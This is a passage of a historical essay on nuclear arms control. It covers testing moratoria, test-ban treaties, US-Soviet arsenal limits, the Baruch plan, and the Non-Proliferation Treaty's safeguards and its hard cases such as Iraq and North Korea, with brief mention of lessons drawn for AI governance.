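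### Fallout and the first moratorium

The American Castle Bravo test of March 1954 was far more powerful than its designers had predicted, and it turned nuclear testing into a public issue. Radioactive ash fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and on Marshall Islanders who lived more than 100 kilometres away. Inspectors found contaminated tuna in Japanese markets, and by 1955 about 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on testing.

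Concern soon spread to people living far from any test site. Explosions in the air produce strontium-90, which drifts around the world and comes down in rain. Cows eat it with the grass, and because it is chemically similar to calcium, children who drink the milk store it in their bones. Scientists in St. Louis asked parents to send in baby teeth and found that strontium-90 levels in the teeth had risen with the testing of the 1950s.

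In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 land stations and some ships, with a right of inspection, could detect underground explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. After a last rush of tests, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped by early November.

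This moratorium consisted of separate declarations, not a treaty. New measurements from Nevada soon suggested that many more earthquakes would look like small explosions than the experts had assumed. The American physicist Albert Latter also showed that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no such declaration, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

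The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would. At a meeting recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a volume of official American records, a Dr. Scoville estimated that the Soviets had probably been arranging logistics since the spring and had pursued design work vigorously since 1958. The Soviets set off 59 explosions by the end of the year, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. Countries set off 178 nuclear explosions in 1962, more than in any other year.

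A pledge halted nuclear tests for almost three years, but it didn't prevent anyone from preparing for more. When the pause ended, this gave an advantage to the side that had kept its test crews ready.

### Three inspections or seven

On 3 September 1961, President Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan asked Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to agree to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They said they wanted to protect the world from fallout and reduce tension, according to a chronology in the Marshall Islands archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. Khrushchev refused. The three governments kept negotiating a ban on all tests, and by early 1963 their most visible disagreement was over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit Soviet territory.

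Inspectors mattered only for underground tests. A test in the air spreads debris that aircraft can collect far from the border, but an underground test may produce only a tremor. In March 1963, the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson reported that American officials believed the Soviet Union could conceal underground explosions below five kilotons.

Both sides had moved towards each other. Kennedy told Khrushchev in a letter archived by The American Presidency Project that the United States had cut its demand from between 12 and 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten. The demand later fell to seven. Khrushchev offered two or three. He believed that an American negotiator had told his side this would be enough, and he had persuaded his colleagues to accept that number. The Americans insisted that he had misunderstood. *Office of the Historian's Telegram From the Department of State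 to the Embassy* shows that in April they were still preparing to deny his account.

That month the American and British ambassadors in Moscow offered about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to a newspaper report in *Papers Past's Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. By then the two sides were little more than one inspection a year apart, but Khrushchev was hinting that he might withdraw his own offer.

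*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Arithmetic shows why experts couldn't settle the question. Suppose that seismologists recorded 20 suspicious tremors a year, that six were secret tests, and that an inspection always revealed a test. Three inspections chosen at random would miss all six tests about 32 percent of the time, and seven would miss them all about 4 percent of the time. But if there was only one secret test, three inspections would miss it 85 percent of the time and seven would miss it 65 percent of the time. Seven inspections were therefore much better at deterring a long series of tests, but neither number could reliably detect a lone test.

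Politics at home made compromise harder. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and his own officials disagreed about how many inspections were necessary, according to *Office of the Historian's Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev regarded the inspectors as likely spies. The governments also hadn't agreed on how large an area each team could search or who would choose its members, so compromising on five inspections would not have produced a treaty by itself.

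The negotiators removed the need for inspectors by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Countries could check for other tests with their own aircraft, listening stations and satellites. In June Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States wouldn't test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't, as *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reported in "Big 3 OK A-Ban Talks In Moscow; U.S. Sets Moratorium on Tests" (1963). On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the air, in outer space and underwater. Negotiators finished the text in ten days.

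The omission also suited people who wanted testing to continue. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty in the Senate on several conditions, including a vigorous programme of underground tests and readiness to resume atmospheric ones. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September 1963.

### Testing continues underground

The table counts nuclear explosions before and after the treaty. Other lists differ slightly, mainly because some count devices that exploded together as a single test.

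| Country | Air, water or space, to end of 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Air, water or space, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The three countries that negotiated the treaty set off about 590 explosions up to the end of 1963 and about 1,200 afterwards. France and China didn't join, and France continued testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980.

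The treaty was a clear success as a health measure. UN scientists estimate that the average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly 5 percent of the dose from natural sources, and had fallen to about 0.005 millisieverts by the end of the century. The treaty did much less to limit weapons. Designers could no longer test the largest bombs or carry out some studies of how explosions affect radar and missiles, but they could develop most of what they wanted by testing underground.

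In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. That was still ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate didn't approve the treaty for 16 years, largely because of disputes over whether the Soviets were cheating, as Michael Krepon recounts in *Arms Control Wonk's The return of nuclear testing?*

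Geology explains much of that dispute. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits seismic waves better than the rock beneath Nevada. An explosion at Semipalatinsk registers about 0.4 magnitude units higher than an equally powerful one in Nevada. Analysts who applied the Nevada scale to Soviet tests would overestimate their power about threefold, so a legal 150-kiloton test could look like one of more than 400 kilotons. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, concluded that the seismic evidence was consistent with Soviet compliance.

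The two governments tested their methods together that year in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. The scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and they calculated the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened. They could use the results to calibrate distant seismic stations. In 1990 the two countries added detailed inspection rules to the treaty, and it finally took effect.

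The experiment worked because both governments already wanted better relations. Panda (2026) argues in *Trust, but P(verify)* that technology limited nuclear verification but the main obstacles were political. The history of the threshold treaty fits that view, although the geology was also a real problem.

### The comprehensive ban and its missing ratifications

The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China held their last tests in 1996, while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Geneva conference required unanimity and ended without it in August 1996 (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). India was the main objector. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the following month.

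The rule that 44 named states must ratify gives each of them a veto over the treaty's entry into force. The 1963 treaty needed only three ratifications and took effect about two months after it was signed. Negotiators of the later treaty wanted to bind every country with nuclear potential, but it has not entered into force and so does not fully bind any of them. The US Senate rejected ratification in 1999, when opponents argued that the arsenal might become unreliable without tests and that inspectors couldn't detect every violation. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States.

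The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to run the treaty, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that more than 90 percent of the planned 337 stations and laboratories were ready. The network picks up tremors, sound waves in the air and sea, and radioactive particles. It can detect an explosion of 500 tons anywhere in the world, half the size its designers aimed for. Russia still operates its 32 sites and sends their data to Vienna.

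The treaty also forbids smaller explosions, but Floyd said the network would never detect those with a yield close to zero. To check for these, the treaty relies on consultation and on-site inspection, which can begin only when it takes effect. In late 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an inspection in Namibia, where organisers had planted evidence of an imaginary test.

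This gap underlies the present dispute. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China denies this, and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the available seismic data inconclusive. The association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their old test sites, such as visits and shared measurements, before the treaty takes effect.

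Trump had already announced, on 30 October 2025, that he was directing the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that some people took this to mean explosive tests and others missile tests, and that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads. The energy secretary said a few days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. By 21 October 2026 the administration still hadn't said clearly whether it would resume explosive testing, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Russia has warned that it will test if the United States does.

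On 30 September 2026 American scientists set off conventional explosives in a large cavity about 300 metres beneath Nevada. The aim was to get better at detecting small nuclear explosions, according to NNSA (2026), a statement from the agency that maintains American warheads. The experiment imitated the method of muffling explosions that Latter described in 1959. In a 1966 test, a cavity in salt weakened the signal about 70-fold. In theory, such a cavity could make a 35-kiloton explosion look like one of 500 tons, but it would have to be enormous and would be hard to dig in secret.

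The list of missing ratifications is unlikely to shrink soon. Iran has not ratified the treaty, and in November 2026 an Iranian diplomat said that American and Israeli attacks on the country's nuclear sites could delay the treaty further, according to Mehr News' *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*.

Even so, the world has seen fewer than a dozen nuclear explosions in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 before, The Korea Times reported. The treaty wasn't the only cause, since the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped testing before negotiations began. But it probably helped keep them from starting again, because countries that have signed a treaty generally accept a duty not to defeat its purpose, and a test big enough to be useful would be hard to hide.

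### Why rivals capped their arsenals

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, and more warheads added little. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon, published the Pentagon's calculations in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). If 400 one-megaton warheads reached the Soviet Union, they would kill about 74 million people and destroy 76 percent of industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise the deaths to 96 million and the share of industry destroyed to 77 percent.

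Missile defences could upset this balance. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. A defence that can stop 100 missiles would do little against a full attack, but it could stop the 100 that the victim has left. In a crisis, the side with the defence might be tempted to strike first, and its rival might fear this and fire before losing its missiles. The rival could also build more missiles, and both sides would then have spent more without becoming safer.

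When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to 200 interceptors, and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers.

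Historians disagree about how far either side accepted its own vulnerability. Daley writes that some of these agreements rested partly on acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability. But in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), the historian John Maurer argues that Nixon's government also used the talks to seek an advantage. The Soviet Union was building missiles quickly while Congress was reluctant to fund American ones, so a freeze on launchers slowed the Soviet buildup. The agreement also allowed both sides to fit several warheads to each missile, and the United States was ahead in doing so.

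The 1987 INF Treaty came from a more specific danger. In 1983 the United States responded to Soviet missiles aimed at Europe by starting to place missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory within about ten minutes. The deployments drew huge protests and gave Soviet leaders very little time to decide whether a warning was real. Removing these missiles therefore made both sides safer without affecting their ability to retaliate.

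| Agreement | Limit on each side | How the other side checked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Existing numbers of long-range missile launchers, for five years | Satellites and other intelligence, which both sides promised not to obstruct | Warhead numbers rose as both sides put several on each missile |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 200 interceptors at two sites, cut to 100 at one site in 1974 | The same | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
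| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections, with inspectors living beside one missile plant in each country | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991; the treaty ended in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers | Exchanges of data, inspections and readings from missile tests | Both sides met the limits by 2001; the treaty expired in 2009 |
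| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Up to 18 inspections a year | Inspections stopped in 2020; the treaty expired in 2026 |

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today, counting retired ones that await dismantling. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, before any treaty capped it. The biggest reductions came as the Cold War was ending, and some happened without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons. The American stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads to 13,700 in a year. The pledges did not provide for inspections, and nobody outside Russia knows exactly how far it carried out its part.

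### After New START

New START was failing before it expired in February 2026. The Covid-19 pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits.

Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides keep the limits for another year, but Trump's government didn't take up the offer. *Kommersant's Садитесь, тройка!* explains that the US government did not want to restrain its arsenal while China was expanding its own, and that it would consider new agreements only if China joined. The newspaper adds that for the first time since the 1970s, Russia and the United States have no formal or tacit limits on their arsenals and are not discussing new ones. A few older agreements remain, but they only reduce the risk of misunderstandings.

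China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. Russia says that future talks must also take account of Britain and France, and the French president has announced that his country will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. An equal ceiling was a natural compromise between two countries of similar strength, but among three or more of different strengths it would either let the smaller ones build up or force the larger ones to make most of the cuts.

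Missile defence is also in dispute again. In May 2026 Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, declared that Trump's planned system of ground- and space-based interceptors threatened strategic stability, according to Gulf Today (2026). The ABM Treaty once addressed the same fear.

At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to *The Korea Times' Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit (2026)*. The declaration repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's joint statement in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won. Five nuclear powers also adopted the phrase in *The White House's P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races (2022)*, and Russia suspended New START 13 months later.

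### Whether fear of extinction drove the restraint

Educated people knew by the mid-1950s that nuclear war might end humanity, but there is little evidence that this possibility produced the treaties of 1963 and 1972. In a manifesto of July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". They gave no probability, and they asked governments to renounce war itself, which none did. They had a less direct influence through the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of the manifesto and brought together scientists from both blocs. In 1962 some of these scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations to reduce the need for inspectors.

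Fallout explains the 1963 treaty better than the risk of extinction does, because the treaty banned the tests that produced most of the fallout but didn't limit the weapons themselves. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov estimated in the late 1950s that each megaton exploded in the air would eventually kill about 10,000 people. By that estimate, the 50-megaton bomb of 1961, which he helped to design, would kill half a million over thousands of years. His estimate assumes that even tiny doses of radiation do proportional harm, which scientists still dispute. His reasoning was based on the expected number of deaths and didn't depend on any chance of human extinction.

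However, the treaty's scope can't show that fallout was decisive, because the tests that caused fallout were also the ones that countries could detect without inspectors. Fallout also doesn't explain the treaty's timing, since the West had offered to ban atmospheric tests alone in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had refused each time. By the time he agreed in July 1963, the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, his quarrel with China had become open, and his scientists had completed a large series of tests. During the talks, the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, cabled Washington that he was only "beginning to piece together a logical theory" of Khrushchev's interest, according to *Office of the Historian's Editorial Note*.

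Historians disagree about which motive for the test ban mattered most. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives much of the credit to protest movements. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the ban as part of a wider settlement that kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. American records show that Kennedy hoped to work with Moscow against China's nuclear programme, and that Harriman raised the subject with Khrushchev.

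Kennedy told Americans on television on 26 July 1963 that the treaty would reduce tension, fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons, and that it would slow the arms race in ways that strengthened American security. He also warned that a full nuclear exchange could kill more than 300 million Americans, Europeans and Russians in under an hour, as well as untold numbers elsewhere. At the time, 300 million people were less than a tenth of the world's population.

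Governments' later actions are stronger evidence than their statements. The superpowers together had about 32,000 warheads when they signed the test ban and about 63,000 in 1986, not counting retired ones. Governments mainly trying to lower the chance of extinction would hardly have doubled the number of weapons that might cause it. The two sides agreed to limits that they could verify and that gave neither an advantage. The threat of mutual destruction gave leaders enough reason to avoid war even if they didn't fear for the rest of humanity, since a president could expect to lose a third of his own country.

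The argument that nuclear war could cause human extinction was stronger in the 1980s. In December 1983, a group of American scientists that included Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze the interiors of continents, which they called nuclear winter. In a companion paper, biologists wrote that human extinction "cannot be excluded". By 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had found much milder cooling with a better climate model, and they put the chance of the worst outcomes at a "vanishingly low level". Newer models again produce severe cooling that lasts for years, and researchers estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Scientists still disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to stay in the air.

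Both leaders knew of this research. In February 1985 Reagan told the *New York Times* that reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might wipe out the Earth as people knew it, and he recalled volcanic eruptions that had brought snow in July. Gorbachev said in 2000 that models of nuclear winter by Russian and American scientists had been "a great stimulus" to act. But Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982, before the research appeared, that a nuclear war could not be won. In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), the historian Lawrence Badash found little sign that the research changed American policy.

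Gorbachev's testimony is the best evidence that fear of extinction influenced a binding treaty, but he gave it 13 years after signing. He made a different argument to the Politburo in October 1986, a week before he met Reagan in Iceland. According to notes from that meeting, he said that without an agreement the Soviet Union would face another round of the arms race and lose, because it was already at the limit of its capabilities.

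## International control and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States proposed that no country should control the dangerous parts of nuclear technology, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1968 the two countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a less ambitious measure in which most countries promised never to build nuclear weapons and five kept theirs.

### An authority that would own the uranium

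In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked a board of consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the board, and J. Robert Oppenheimer taught the others the physics. Their report, published that March, rejected a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors. Under such a ban, a country could legally build an enrichment plant for electricity and later switch it to weapons, so inspectors would have to judge the country's intentions.

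The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and thorium and run the enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Countries would do the safer work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine and generating power from fuel that the authority had made hard to use in a bomb. Cheating would be easy to recognise, because any country that mined or enriched uranium for itself would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would be warned and would still have plants on theirs.

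President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added automatic punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, because he saw little use in a penalty that the violator could block. But the veto was the Soviet Union's only reliable protection in the United Nations, where the United States could usually count on a majority. Baruch also wanted the controls to be working before the United States gave up its bombs.

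Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would outlaw nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and negotiators would work out the controls separately. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

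Historians and AI researchers explain the refusal in several ways. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), attribute the loss of support to Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, stress that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that American leaders didn't want to give up the advantages of their monopoly and offered terms that Moscow was almost bound to reject. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Stalin had made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, so a fairer offer might have failed too.

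These explanations are compatible, and even governments that trusted each other more would have struggled to settle the dispute over timing. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviets would have revealed their mines and stopped their bomb programme while the United States still had about nine bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed those bombs before anyone could look for secret Soviet plants. Matching the concessions step by step would have reduced the risk to each side, but the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb.

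Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless regard the period as a rare time when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. The opportunity soon passed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years after Baruch's speech. Crises can briefly make radical proposals respectable, and some researchers have revived the idea of international ownership for AI.

### The bargain of 1968

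American policy then moved towards sharing the technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to help countries use atomic energy peacefully, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Research reactors spread quickly, and so did the skills needed for a weapons programme. By the end of 1964 France and China had joined the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in testing bombs.

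Boudreaux and colleagues think a treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. The United States didn't want its allies starting nuclear wars that it would have to join. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968.

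Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to make them and accepted inspections. In exchange, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. India, Sweden and others had asked for specific steps, such as an end to testing, but the article names none and sets no deadline. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that governments must both hold such negotiations and bring them to a conclusion, but they have yet to start talks on eliminating all nuclear weapons.

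The rest of the bargain better explains why countries stay in the NPT. A country that gives up the bomb benefits when its neighbours give it up too. Argentina and Brazil both had secret enrichment programmes in the 1980s, and neither would have gained much if both had ended up with weapons. They opened their plants to each other's inspectors and joined the treaty in the 1990s. For a country in that position, the treaty is worth keeping even if the United States and Russia never disarm.

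### How inspectors keep count

Safeguards begin when a non-nuclear state signs an agreement with the IAEA, declares all its nuclear material, and supplies the designs of the plants that handle it. Inspectors visit to check that each plant matches its design, because an undeclared pipe or room could be used to remove material.

The plant's operators then keep accounts of the material. They start with the stock at the beginning of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with a physical count. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal, since powder sticks to pipes and no instrument is perfect.

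The IAEA uses the *significant quantity* to decide how much missing nuclear material matters. This is roughly the amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figures allow for material lost during manufacture. The agency also sets targets for how quickly it should detect a diversion, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target for noticing a loss |
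|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and modern designers can use less. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA should cut its thresholds for bomb-ready material to about an eighth of their existing levels.

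Inspectors count fuel rods, weigh containers, measure radiation, and take samples for laboratories. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. These methods work well at an ordinary reactor, where the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies. Keeping track of material is much harder at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. A large plant can handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the yearly measurements are accurate to within 1 percent, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could disappear within the margin of error. The IAEA therefore measures more often at such plants and watches them continuously, but measurements alone still can't show that no plutonium is missing.

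The IAEA can't punish states itself. If inspectors find a serious discrepancy that the state doesn't explain, the director general tells the agency's 35-country board. The board can declare the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. Those five are also the nuclear powers the NPT recognises.

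### Nine states instead of twenty-five

President Kennedy said at a press conference in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists nine nuclear-armed countries. Five of them tested nuclear weapons before the treaty existed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal. South Africa also built nuclear weapons but gave them up.

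Having nine nuclear states rather than 25 probably makes nuclear war less likely. Nine countries form 36 pairs that could fight one, whereas 25 would form 300. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, so the danger wouldn't rise in proportion, but each new arsenal would bring its own risk of accident, theft and false alarm. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that a gradual spread might instead make the world more stable, because nuclear-armed states fight each other cautiously. Scott Sagan replied that the armed forces that control the weapons make mistakes, and that new nuclear states may lack the civilian control and technical safeguards needed to catch them.

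However, Kennedy's figure is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty, because it reflected how many countries could build a bomb more than how many were trying. Moeed Yusuf reviewed decades of such forecasts in *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) and found that they usually exaggerated how fast nuclear weapons would spread. Only about 30 countries have seriously explored nuclear weapons, and several, including Sweden, had lost interest by the time the treaty opened for signature.

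### How much did the treaty cause?

Comparing members with non-members would overstate the treaty's effect. Suppose 100 countries that never wanted a bomb join, ten that might want one stay out, and four of those ten build one. None of the members and 40 percent of the non-members would then have the bomb, even though the treaty didn't affect whether any country built one.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined each one was to accept a commitment like the NPT, then compared countries that had ratified it with similarly inclined countries that had not. Those that had ratified were still substantially less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. A 2007 study by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke also found that members were less likely to start a weapons programme,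 but it found no sign that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's method clearly improves on the simple comparison, but a government's willingness to sign treaties on other subjects may be a poor guide to its secret military plans. Also, some countries ratified because a powerful ally pushed them to. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy argues that West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions because the United States threatened to withdraw its protection. If so, West Germany's ratification was partly a result of American pressure.

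American pressure curbed nuclear weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan after the NPT alone had failed to stop them. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975 while running a secret weapons programme and buying a plant from France to extract plutonium. It cancelled the purchase in early 1976 after the United States warned that the deal would endanger their alliance and American help with nuclear power. Taiwan, also a member of the treaty, kept returning to weapons research until the United States made it close a reactor in 1988.

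Other scholars emphasise what governments wanted. Etel Solingen argues in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that leaders who depended on foreign trade and investment had little to gain from a bomb that would frighten investors and trading partners. Most governments had no enemy that a bomb would deter, or lacked the money to build one.

The treaty and American pressure worked together. Other countries accepted the evidence that inspections gave Washington, and a general rule made it easier for Washington to refuse an ally without singling that ally out. A government that wanted to stop could also sign the treaty and receive some assurance about its neighbours. The treaty therefore probably prevented a few arsenals, perhaps including some in countries that never started a weapons programme. But it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the nine countries that have nuclear weapons and the 25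 once feared.

### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and used its membership as cover. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein then expanded a secret enrichment programme that eventually employed thousands of people. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha but saw only the buildings Iraq had declared. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its scientists also began rushing to make one bomb from the highly enriched fuel the inspectors were monitoring.

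The 1991 Gulf War interrupted Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and they uncovered and dismantled the programme. The discovery showed that it was not enough for safeguards to check whether declared material was still in place. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which countries provide more information and let inspectors visit and take samples at undeclared places. More than 140 countries have brought it into force.

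The wider powers worked in Iraq. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, partly on the claim that Iraq had done so, and found after the invasion that it had not.

South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty. It began dismantling them after Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from nearby Angola, as the Cold War was ending and the white government was preparing to negotiate with the black majority. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and revealed the bombs in March 1993. Inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much weapons material it should have made, then compared this with what South Africa had handed over. They found no sign that anything was missing. The treaty didn't cause the decision to disarm, but it gave the government a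 way to prove that it had done so and to end its nuclear isolation.

### Leaving, or never joining

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and declared in 1992 that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once. IAEA laboratories analysed samples from the site and found traces of several separations. When the agency asked to inspect two waste sites, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving.

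Article X of the treaty, like the exit clause of the 1963 test ban, lets a party withdraw on three months' notice because of extraordinary events. In June 1993, North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003, North Korea declared that its 1993 notice had one day left to run. The IAEA again reported the country to the Security Council, which took no action that year. North Korea exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

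Inspectors found signs of a North Korean violation in 1992, about 14 years before the country's first nuclear test, but governments lacked an acceptable way to enforce the treaty. China opposed strong sanctions, and North Korean artillery could have killed many people in Seoul in response to an attack. The case also exposed a gap in the treaty, since a country can acquire nuclear skills and plants as a member and then leave with them. NPT members still disagree about whether North Korea has legally left.

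India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so their nuclear weapons programs did not violate it. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Israel built its arsenal using a reactor supplied by France and has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

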